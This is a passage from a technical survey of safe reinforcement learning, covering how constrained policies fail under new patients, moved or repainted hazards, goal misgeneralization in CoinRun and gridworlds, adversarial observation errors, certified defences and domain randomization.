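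The difference between the table's two columns probably comes from the patients, not from the move from one-day training to seven-day tests. Kwon and colleagues state that their results for the training patients also come from seven-day episodes. If so, both columns cover the same length of time but different patients. The table doesn't isolate the effect of going from one day to seven.

The use of clinical measures matters more. The agents never trained on time in range. They trained with a limit of 100 on a cost that adds up penalties for low, high and fast-changing glucose, and that limit is loose in some directions. Take a patient whose glucose stays at 225 mg/dL all day. By the published formula, each five-minute step costs

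$$0.35 \times \frac{225 - 180}{50} = 0.315,$$

and the 288 steps of a day cost about 91. This patient would spend no time at all in the healthy range, and the policy would still be within its budget.

So a time in range of 75% doesn't prove that a policy exceeded its cost limit. The table shows only that policies were clinically safe on one patient and unsafe on others. It doesn't report how $J_c$ compares with $d$ for the unseen patients. Kwon and colleagues argue that the trained cost is a reasonable proxy for clinical danger, because training runs with a lower cost also had a lower risk index. That correlation may depend heavily on PCPO, whose results lie far from the rest.

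There are still good reasons to prefer the clinical measures, since they mean the same thing for every algorithm and are what a doctor would care about. But the reward in this simulator is mostly a predicted reduction in the same glucose penalties that make up the cost. Reward and safety are therefore nearly the same goal, so the study can't separate a failure to transfer the constraint from a failure to transfer task skill.

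### More agents and more obstacles

The environment can also become more crowded. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of simulated robots to reach goals without hitting obstacles or one another. Training used three agents, with three obstacles on flat maps and six for drones in three dimensions. The tests used up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size. A policy network normally needs a fixed number of inputs, but these policies use a graph neural network, which can combine information from any number of nearby neighbours.

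The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for the whole episode. This is stricter than a cost budget, since an agent fails after one collision. The success rate is the share of agents that stay safe and also reach their goals.

The comparison methods included a multi-agent Lagrangian algorithm, several methods that penalize violations by a fixed or growing amount, and DGPPO, which learns a function that identifies safe states. Guo and colleagues report that none of them stayed safe as the number of agents increased, and that they often broke down altogether. As with the DeepMind test, the declines are shown as curves, without a table of values.

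Some decline would occur even if the robots handled each encounter as well as before. Suppose any two agents have a 1% chance of colliding during an episode, independently of the others. With three agents, each has two others to avoid and stays safe with probability $0.99^2$, or 98%. With 21 agents, each has 20 others, and the probability falls to $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. Dividing collisions by the number of encounters would correct for this, much as cost per step corrects for longer episodes. Any remaining decline would reflect situations that don't arise with three agents, such as a robot with neighbours closing in on every side.

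Guo and colleagues' own method, which does not rely on a learned constraint, kept its safety rate near 100% in the crowded tests. A network picks short-term target positions, and a fixed controller then alters each movement so that the robot keeps enough distance to brake. When simple goal-seeking replaced the learned targets, the controller still kept at least 96.9% of agents safe in all six environments, compared with 32% to 74% for goal-seeking without it. However, the controller needs a model of how the robots move, and the tests changed the number of robots but not their dynamics. They therefore did not show how the method performs with a wrong estimate of braking strength, which would be harder for it to handle.

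### What the benchmarks vary

Few standard benchmarks would reveal these failures, because researchers usually train and evaluate a policy on the same task. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots, multi-agent tasks and more realistic camera-based tasks, and compares 16 algorithms across 54 environments. As in Safety Gym, goals already move to random places during training, so a new goal position in a test is not a distribution shift.

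CRAX has a similar design but runs on faster software. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and its main comparison trains and scores each algorithm on the same task at the same level. Training on level 1 and testing on level 3 could provide a shift, and an appendix covers the transfer of safety. However, what changes between levels depends on the task. In the goal task, a higher level adds hazards and shrinks the goals, so the cost still measures the same harm in a harder environment. In a task with a many-legged robot called Spider, each level adds another leg that must stay off the ground. A level 1 policy would fail at level 2 because the rules changed, so its failure wouldn't measure how well it follows the old rules.

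CRAX's speed may matter more than its levels. Tomilin and colleagues use ten seeds per result and report training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that run on CPUs. At that speed, it becomes practical to test every trained policy on dozens of altered simulators.

Some test suites do include deliberate changes. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets the experimenter disturb the motor commands, the sensor readings, or the robot's mass and inertia, and repeat the same disturbance for every algorithm. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses navigation tasks that place goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map in training and towards the edges in testing. It is about agents that adapt by reading their own recent history, but the placement rule would work for testing any policy.

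That paper uses "out-of-distribution" only for shifts like the move from centre to edge. It classes tests that only introduce new parameter values within the same family of tasks as unseen but in-distribution. Kwon and colleagues call their new patients out-of-distribution, although these too differ from the training patient only in parameter values. However, a single training patient hardly forms a distribution. The same label can therefore cover shifts of very different severity, so comparing two studies requires knowing the parameter ranges each used in training and testing.

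## Why do agents enter hazards that have moved or look different?

Suppose a robot trains in a single room where the only hazard is always against the north wall. It could learn to avoid the hazard's markings or to keep away from the north wall. Both rules produce the same actions throughout training, and therefore the same reward and constraint violations, so the training signal doesn't favor either one. If someone then moves the hazard to the south wall, without changing the floor, motors or sensors, a robot that avoids the markings stays safe, but one that avoids the north wall may drive straight into the hazard.

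A policy can learn to avoid a hazard by relying on a cue such as its position or colour. Position is a bad cue if hazards can move, and colour is a bad one if it can change. A policy can also use no cue at all and memorize a route that happens to miss the hazard. Any of these strategies can give a perfect safety record in training as long as the hazard's position and colour stay the same.

### Lava that moves by one cell

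*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests whether agents avoid a hazard that has moved, using a small grid called the lava world. The agent moves one cell at a time and must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single map and is then tested with the bridge over the lava one cell higher or lower. According to DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems*, the shortest path in training runs right beside the lava, and the shift puts lava across that path.

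Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. On the test map, their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score 40, and one that pushed against a wall for the whole episode would score −100. Agents failed both by running straight at the lava and by bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

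Running into the lava violates a safety constraint, but bumping into a wall for 100 steps does not. The average return combines these two failures, so it shows that both algorithms failed the test but not how often they would have broken a constraint. The scores also somewhat overstate performance, because Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their training runs.

The agents had the information they needed to avoid the lava, because their input was a grid of numbers that marked the contents of every cell. But the lava never moved in training, so a policy could ignore the numbers marking lava and still score perfectly. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses these gridworlds, the agent observes only its own coordinates, so it can learn only which positions are dangerous and cannot detect a moved obstacle before reaching it.

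Leike and colleagues suggest two kinds of policy that could pass the test. One detects the lava and steers around it. The other takes the route that stays farthest from the lava in the training map, which leaves a margin in case the lava has moved and the policy can't detect it. Ordinary training doesn't favour this route because it takes more steps, just as it didn't make the braking robot stop farther from its hazard.

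### More training maps

Leike and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case by using a single training map. They point out that an agent trained on many variants of the lava world wouldn't need to generalize nearly as far to handle the test map.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied how much it helps to train on more maps. They trained agents on varying numbers of 5-by-5 gridworlds and tested them on new maps drawn from the same distribution. After training on 1,000 maps, standard agents were close to optimal on those maps but still ran into catastrophes on new ones. The new maps had the same kinds of hazard, but the agents had learned rules that worked on the 1,000 training layouts and sometimes failed on others.

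Two changes made catastrophes much rarer in the gridworlds, though neither eliminated them. The first was an ensemble, which trains several networks separately and averages their estimates of how good each action is. Suppose moving right on a new map leads to a fatal cell. Three networks estimate the value of this move at −40, −45 and +10, and all three estimate the value of moving up at 5. An agent using only the third network would move right and die. The average for moving right is −25, so an agent using the ensemble moves up. This works when the networks have learned different bad cues, so that they don't all make the same mistake.

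The second was a blocking classifier, a separate network that learns to recognize dangerous actions and block them. Its task is easier than the policy's because it doesn't need to find the goal. But it learns from the same limited set of maps, so it can miss dangers on new ones.

Kenton and colleagues also tested agents in a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. They tried ensembles and dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it, but neither significantly reduced catastrophes. They did not try the blocking classifier in CoinRun.

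Their explanation is that danger is local in the gridworld but delayed in CoinRun. In the gridworld, the mistake is a single step into a neighbouring fatal cell, so an agent that checks the cells around it can always avoid it. In CoinRun, the mistake may be a jump that starts many steps before the collision. Once in the air, the agent may have no action left that would save it, so a method that corrects only the last step acts too late. The braking robot has the same problem.

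In CoinRun, a catastrophe within the next few steps was still more likely when the ensemble's networks disagreed, so their disagreement could serve as a signal to ask a human to take over. This would help only if the human still had time to prevent the collision.

*Understanding RL Vision*, a study of what networks learn when they play CoinRun, includes a larger test of training variety. CoinRun can generate any number of random levels, and the experimenters varied the number used in training from 100 to 100,000. They trained two networks for each number and tested them on 10,000 familiar and 10,000 new levels, sampled with replacement. The table gives the average of the two networks.

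| Training levels | Training levels failed (%) | New levels failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 37.0 |
| 300 | 0.16 | 32.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 25.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.53 | 0.7 |

The networks with the best training scores did worst on new levels. With 1,000 training levels, the networks failed about a quarter of new levels. These failures include any level the agent didn't complete, so they aren't all collisions. Kenton and colleagues still saw catastrophes in their gridworlds with the same number of training levels.

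A network trained on 100 levels seems to have memorized routes. Its estimate of success rose smoothly as the level went on, which suggests that it had learned how many steps remained. It did this using irrelevant background objects. With 100,000 levels, most of the features the researchers examined corresponded to things that matter in the game, such as enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers judged the features by eye and describe this part of the evidence as illustrative.

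Safety Gym has an advantage here because its layouts change, and ten million training steps cover 10,000 of them. The number of layouts needed in CoinRun may not apply to other tasks, but a robot that trains in a single scanned building is much closer to the top of the table, where agents train on few layouts, than to the bottom.

### Agents that run past the coin

Varying one part of the scene during training doesn't make up for keeping another part fixed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 random CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still got through the levels competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. The agents had learned to move right, which in training always led to the coin.

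Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent stays capable but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. For goal misgeneralization to occur, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the true goal in training but not in the test. Both conditions are common, so the outcome depends mostly on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

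An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a scripted agent that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from dodging monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

Agents became much better at going to the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes. An agent trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear in training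 was quite large.

#### From coins to hazards

These experiments moved the goal but didn't change how hazards were placed. Enemies and obstacles appeared in new positions on every level, in both training and testing. The agents could still dodge them, which fits the idea that a skill carries over when training varies what it depends on. The opposite experiment would keep the hazards in one place during training and vary the coin's position. If the same explanation holds, the agent would find the coin anywhere but avoid the places where the hazards were during training. The lava world comes closest to this experiment, but it kept both the lava and the goal in fixed positions.

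Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents only on levels like those in training, where the coin was usually at the end. On the altered levels, they counted missed coins. Their figures therefore can't show whether moving the coin made the agents less safe.

Hazards may be harder to learn correctly than coins. A successful agent reaches the coin in almost every episode, so it constantly gets evidence about what earns the reward. But once an agent has learned to avoid hazards, it rarely touches one, so it gets little evidence if it is using the wrong cue to recognize them.

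A cost budget can weaken the correction further. Suppose hazards are in their usual places in 98% of training episodes and somewhere else in the other 2%. A policy that avoids only the usual places has a cost of 20 in ordinary episodes and 60 in the unusual ones. Its average cost is

$$0.98 \times 20 + 0.02 \times 60 = 20.8,$$

which is within a budget of 25. The Lagrange multiplier falls, and training has little reason to teach the policy to recognize hazards. If every layout is unusual after training, the cost return is 60. The agents in CoinRun lost the full reward for each coin they missed, with no allowance for a few misses. A 2% mixture that was enough to teach them about coins might therefore not be enough to teach a constrained policy about hazards, though none of these experiments used a cost budget.

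A network that monitors danger may also learn a different cue than the policy does. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values to positions at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's values favored staying at the wall. Many constrained algorithms add a second critic that estimates future cost. If this critic learns a different cue than the policy does, its estimates could be wrong where the policy is safe, or low where the policy is about to enter a hazard.

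### Hazards that look different

An agent may enter a hazard that looks different if its network relied on the feature that changed. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. If a network had learned to avoid a yellow line in the same way, it would steer around a harmless yellow object and drive over the dangerous line once it was repainted red. The result comes from one pair of objects, and another network might favour shape.

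*Understanding RL Vision* reports a more direct test on hazards, in which CoinRun's buzzsaws were invisible but still deadly. The agent failed 32.20% of levels because of a buzzsaw, up from 0.37% when it could see them. Failures from all other causes stayed below half a percent, so the agent remained good at the rest of the game. An agent that sees only the current image can dodge an invisible object only by luck, so 32% is close to the worst that a change in appearance could do here. A buzzsaw in an unfamiliar colour would probably cause fewer failures if the network could still recognize it by other features.

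In one experiment, researchers found a feature inside an agent's network that responded to buzzsaws, and they edited the network's weights to remove the feature's effect. Failures from buzzsaws rose to 12.76%, well below the 32.20% when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. This is some evidence that overlapping cues offer some protection when one of them changes, although training doesn't deliberately provide them.

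Familiar hazards can also become hard to recognize against an unfamiliar background. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of earlier images, so it drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another case, the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and its estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% for one step. That error was harmless, but a robot that mistakes harmless objects for hazards loses reward, and a designer may respond by making it less cautious.

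### Obstacles near the edge instead of the centre

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, moved the obstacles under a cost budget. In their grid-world task, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 by 9 map that contains 25 obstacles, and each step onto an obstacle costs 1. Obstacles and goals move from the centre towards the edge, as in the *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* tests. The probability of an obstacle at a cell depends on the cell's distance $D$ from the centre:

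$$p_{\text{train}} \propto e^{-\alpha D}, \qquad p_{\text{test}} \propto e^{\alpha D}.$$

Moeini and colleagues argue that this shift is harder than the usual test, in which new goals appear between familiar ones. An agent trained with goals on the black squares of a chessboard can reach a white square by blending routes it has already learned.

They prove that the total variation distance between the two distributions approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Their experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, which produces a milder shift. A cell next to the centre is then about ten times as likely as a corner cell to receive an obstacle in training, and about a tenth as likely in testing. The total variation distance for the position of a single obstacle is roughly 0.5, so most cells near the edge would have held an obstacle in some training maps, just less often.

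The agents can't see the obstacles or the goal, so visual cues can't mislead them. They observe their own position, and a simulated robot in a second task also senses its own motion but has no lidar. They could still enter the test obstacles if they had learned to expect danger in the centre and safety at the edge. To correct this expectation, the agents receive a record of their earlier steps, rewards and costs as input, which they use to adapt without further training.

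With SCARED, the method Moeini and colleagues propose, the cost per episode fell and the reward rose as the record grew, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. A second method, trained to imitate the training histories of other constrained algorithms, received the same kind of record. It did fairly well on the grid, but its costs did not fall in the robot task. Correcting the old expectation therefore depended on how the agent learned to use the cost record, as well as on having it.

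An agent that can't see obstacles has to hit some of them to find out where they are. The budgets allowed for these collisions, with limits of 1 to 10 obstacle steps per episode on the grid and 10 to 50 in the robot task. Where even one contact is unacceptable, the agent can't learn the new layout from cost signals and has to recognize a hazard before touching it.

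## How do small errors in what the agent observes cause violations?

Even an agent that recognizes every hazard can exceed its limit on unsafe steps if its sensors are slightly wrong. Suppose a robot earns reward for running fast, and every step above 1.5 m/s counts as unsafe. It has learned to run at 1.48 m/s. If its speedometer starts to read 0.05 m/s too low, the robot speeds up until the reading is 1.48 again. Its true speed is then 1.53 m/s, so every step is unsafe. It also covers 3% more ground, so its reward rises.

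Liu and colleagues studied such errors in the same paper where they proved that the best policy uses its whole budget. In their setup, the policy acts on a false reading $\nu(s)$ of the true state $s$, but the next state still depends on $s$ and the action under the original dynamics. The false reading must be within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. Their experiments measure distance by the largest error in any single number, so $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows every number in the observation to be off by up to 0.05 at once.

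### Two ways to pick the false reading

The maximum-cost attack gives the policy whichever allowed reading leads to the highest expected cost. The maximum-reward attack instead gives it the one that leads to the highest expected reward. This second attack can also cause violations, even though ordinary training has the same aim. A policy that acts on false readings is still a rule that assigns actions to true states, so if the attack raises the best policy's reward at all, the result is a tempting policy, and every tempting policy exceeds the budget.

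An operator who monitors only reward would see a robot doing its job as well as before, or better. Liu and colleagues call such an attack stealthy. They point out that speed and distance to the goal are easy to track, while there may be no sign of a collision before it happens.

The proof covers only the best policy, and only errors large enough to raise its reward. A trained policy that starts below its budget could gain a little reward under attack and still stay within that budget.

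### What one false reading can do

For a single false reading at state $s$, followed by true ones, Liu and colleagues proved that

$$\tilde V_c(s) \;\le\; V_c(s) + 2\epsilon L\, C_m \Big(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $V_c(s)$ is the expected future cost from $s$ with true readings, and $\tilde V_c(s)$ is the same quantity with the false reading. $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. $L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input. If two readings are a distance $x$ apart, the total variation distance between their action probabilities is at most $Lx$.

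With $C_m = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound on the increase is $0.1 \times (p_s + 99)$, or about 10 units of discounted cost. Halving $L$, so that the policy reacts half as sharply to changes in its observations, halves the bound. A policy with $L = 0$ would be unaffected by observation errors only because it would ignore its sensors.

Liu and colleagues take the $p_s$ term as a reason to keep away from unsafe states. The advice is sound, but $p_s$ has little effect on their bound. Reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers the bound only from 10 to 9.9, because the second term assumes that one wrong action could make every later step unsafe, wherever the robot is. The same reasoning gives a tighter bound. If $\Delta(s)$ is the difference in expected future cost between the worst and the best action at $s$, a false reading adds at most $L\epsilon\Delta(s)$ to the expected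 cost. $\Delta$ might be 0.2 in the middle of an open floor, where the reading would add at most 0.01, and 20 for a robot approaching a hazard at full speed, where it could add 1.

A second bound covers errors at every step of the episode. With the same values, it allows the discounted cost to increase by more than 20,000, although that cost can't exceed 100. It guarantees an increase below 1 only if $L\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005, so evidence about whole episodes has to come from experiments.

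### How much cost the attacks cause

Liu and colleagues trained a car, a drone and an ant-like robot on the running and circling tasks described earlier, using the Stooke version of the Lagrangian method and a budget of 5. The table gives the cost per episode for policies with no defence, averaged over 50 episodes and five seeds.

| Task | Steps per episode | $\epsilon$ | No error | Random error | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack | Change in reward, maximum-reward attack |
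|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | +11% |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.025 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | +4% |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 | +2% |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 | −34% |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | −83% |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | +24% |

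Every policy stayed within budget when it received true readings but went far over under both attacks. In Car-Run, 92% of steps became unsafe while the reward rose. But in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack lowered the reward so much that an operator would have noticed.

The attacks are approximations, which probably explains why one meant to raise reward sometimes lowered it. They pick each false reading using learned estimates of future reward or cost that assume all later readings will be true. In Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, the maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attack, which would be impossible if the maximum-cost attack were exact. The true worst-case cost is therefore at least as high as the larger of the two cost figures in each row.

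Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning were less reliable at causing violations. An attack that minimizes reward left the cost at 1.2 or less in all four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it. The attack that changes the agent's actions the most left the cost near zero in Car-Run, where random errors pushed the cost over budget. In Drone-Circle, however, it raised the cost to 42.0, more than any other attack did. A robustness test that looks for a drop in reward could therefore miss most of the danger.

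Total cost can also understate the damage if the errors end an episode early. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on one of the Drone-Circle policies that Liu and colleagues had released. As $\epsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of unsafe steps rose from 9% to 26% and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, but the total cost fell at the larger values of $\epsilon$. Early endings may also have kept the Drone-Circle totals in the table low.

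The same researchers found a clear case of a hidden violation in a driving simulator, where cost counts the steps the car spends above 10 km/h. Under attack, the car's cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while its reward fell only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7.

### Training on false readings

Liu and colleagues propose running one of the attacks during training as a defence. The policy collects its episodes while acting on false readings, so the Lagrange multiplier responds to the cost under attack. To meet the budget under attack, the policy has to stay below it in normal conditions. The radius $\epsilon$ starts small and grows, because a strong attack at the beginning can stop the agent from exploring.

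The next table shows the resulting costs, again with a budget of 5. The reward columns compare each defended policy with the undefended one when all readings are accurate.

| Task | Trained against maximum cost: cost under maximum-cost / maximum-reward attack | Change in reward | Trained against maximum reward: cost under maximum-cost / maximum-reward attack | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
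| Car-Run | 0.0 / 0.0 | −10% | 0.0 / 0.0 | −11% |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 / 13.5 | −24% | 3.6 / 6.6 | −35% |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 / 5.3 | −12% | 1.0 / 1.6 | −15% |
| Car-Circle | 1.4 / 9.0 | −40% | 2.2 / 1.7 | −39% |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 / 11.2 | −56% | 6.8 / 2.4 | −49% |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 / 9.0 | −35% | 5.7 / 3.0 | −34% |

The defence greatly cut costs, but it also reduced reward by between a tenth and more than half. Liu and colleagues proved that a policy that stays within budget under the exact maximum-cost attack also does so under every error of size $\epsilon$. The defence didn't deliver this guarantee in practice. All six policies trained against an approximation of that attack stayed within budget under it, but five exceeded the budget under the maximum-reward attack. Training on random errors helped even less. In Car-Run, it reduced the cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but the maximum-cost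 attack still caused a cost of 183.8.

Another defence is meant to reduce $L$ directly by penalizing the policy for acting differently on true and false readings. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained this way usually kept their reward but exceeded the cost budget, with a cost of 122.7 in Ant-Run under the maximum-reward attack. When they generated the penalty's false readings with that same attack, three of the six policies learned almost nothing. They argue that the penalty forces the policy to treat promising readings like ordinary ones, which discourages it from finding better behaviour.

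Fan and colleagues retested the released policies with their own attack and got nearly the opposite ranking. On Drone-Run, the undefended policy had a cost of 65.6, while the two trained against attacks had costs of 108.2 and 210.3. The smoothness penalty combined with the maximum-cost attack did best, with costs of 0.8, 9.9 and 0.0 on three tasks, though it halved the reward on Drone-Run. These tests used $\epsilon = 0.10$, two to four times the radius Liu and colleagues list for training. They also used only one trained network per defence, so the ranking could change with more. The results still suggest that training against errors of 0.025 gives little protection at 0.10.

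More cautious policies sometimes withstood attacks too, even without being trained against them. Fan and colleagues also attacked Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, one of the algorithms from the diabetes study. These policies drove more slowly than the usual policy and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had zero cost at $\epsilon \le 0.10$. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the usual policy.

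#### Errors that persist

A drifting sensor keeps pushing the policy in the same direction, while an attack that picks each reading separately can push it left at one step and right at the next. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested errors that are linked over time, with a limit on how much they can change from one step to the next. On two tasks with a rolling ball, policies trained against the maximum-cost attack had costs of 25.3 and 29.3 under these errors, compared with 8.6 and 4.6 under the attack they had trained on.

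Xu and colleagues' own method estimates the highest future cost that any error within $\epsilon$ could cause, and applies the budget to that estimate. It reduced the two costs to 3.8 and 1.6, but earned 7% to 17% less reward than the undefended policy across four tasks. On all four, it did slightly worse than the older defence under the plain maximum-cost attack. Some of its advantage may come from the test, because they built their time-linked attack using the same kind of cost estimate as the defence.

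### Defences with a guarantee

A certificate would rule out violations under every error up to a given size, including those no one has thought to test. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, developed one for simulated driving. Their policy has two parts: one network estimates the positions of other cars from an image, and another picks an action from those positions. The certificate takes three steps:

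1. Compute limits on the positions that the first network could output for any image within $\epsilon$ of the true one.
2. Find every action that the second network could pick for positions within those limits.
3. Simulate each of those actions, and repeat from the states they lead to.

If no branch reaches a collision or a near miss, the policy is certified safe for errors up to $\epsilon$ over the steps checked. Wu and colleagues checked 5 to 15 steps. Policies trained to keep both the position estimates and the final actions stable earned meaningful certificates, but undefended policies and those with basic adversarial training did not. The method needs a simulator that predicts the next state correctly, so its certificates may not hold if the road is more slippery than in the simulator.

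Smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deliberately adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. Small errors then get lost in the noise, which limits their effect on the total reward. *CROP* (2021) also uses smoothing to guarantee a minimum reward. Neither guarantee limits cost, but the formula in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* works for any episode total. If a smoothed policy exceeds a cost of 25 in a fraction $p$ of episodes, then errors of total size $B$ can raise that fraction to at most

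$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 1\%$ and $B = \sigma$, the limit is about 9%.

$B$ combines the errors of the whole episode, so even small errors can make it large. An error of size 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps gives $B = 0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$. To get the 9% limit, the designer would have to add noise about 30 times as large as the error at each step. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that too much noise lowers the reward. A robot with such noisy sensor readings may also have trouble avoiding hazards.

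*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) checks actions while the system is running. It computes every state that could have produced the current reading, given a maximum error. If the planned action would be unsafe from any of them, a filter replaces it with the action whose worst outcome is safest. In one test, a simulated aircraft taxied down a runway using low-resolution camera images. An attack steered the aircraft off the runway only when the filter was off. Each check took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1-second control step.

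The guarantee depends on a model of the dynamics, a correct limit on the error, and a steering direction that is safe for every state the robot might be in. An obstacle straight ahead can violate the last condition, because the robot should steer left from some of its possible positions and right from others. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that filters of this type become too cautious in such cases, while filters that check only the estimated state and add a margin tend to allow collisions as the error grows. The limit on the error is also hard to know for learned perception, which can fail badly on unfamiliar images. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses this problem.

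### From attacks to ordinary sensor noise

A worst-case attack can greatly exaggerate the risk from ordinary sensor noise, because ordinary noise isn't chosen to cause harm. The best evidence comes from a small robot car that Fan and colleagues drove around an indoor track. The car left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack. With random errors under the same limit, it stayed on the track in all five runs, and its cost was about the same as with no errors.

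A rough calculation shows why an attack can have a much larger effect than random errors. The car's policy receives 130 numbers, 128 of which summarize the camera image. Suppose its steering is equally sensitive to each of them. An attack can make all 130 errors push the steering the same way, while independent random errors mostly cancel. If the attack shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$, and random errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the attack's effect is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical random effect, or about 20 times for this car. Random errors also tend to cancel from one step to the next.

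But ordinary noise isn't always harmless. Random errors alone broke the budget in four of the six tasks in the first table. Real sensor errors also often persist, so they don't cancel over time. For example, a speedometer may always read low, or a lidar may overestimate every distance. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies small drones that have to keep their distance from one another when satellite positioning is poor. It considers correcting the observations before they reach the policy, as an alternative to correcting the actions.

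A policy that passes an exact worst-case test is safe under any ordinary noise of the same size, but failing the test doesn't show that ordinary noise would cause a violation. The error size tested may also be unrealistic. These experiments apply one $\epsilon$ to every number in the observation, whatever its units, so 0.05 can mean five centimetres for a position and 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, for an angle. A robot with a precise compass and poor positioning might never have an angle error that large, while its position error could be ten times larger.

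## Does randomizing the simulator keep a policy within its budget?

A designer who doesn't know how slippery the real floor will be can train the robot on many simulated floors. This is called domain randomization, and it takes four steps:

1. Choose which physical parameters to vary, and a range for each, such as friction between 0.6 and 0.8.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter and set up the simulator with those values.
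3. Run the policy and record its rewards and costs. The policy usually doesn't receive the values as input.
4. Update the network to increase the average reward over all the simulators drawn, then repeat.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside disturbances as common choices for randomization. The method has a good record for task skill. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 object detector that trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, yet located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

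The natural way to add a cost budget is to average the cost as well. If $\xi$ is one set of parameters, $\mu$ the distribution it comes from and $P_\xi$ the resulting dynamics, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_r(\pi, P_\xi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c(\pi, P_\xi)\big] \le d.$$

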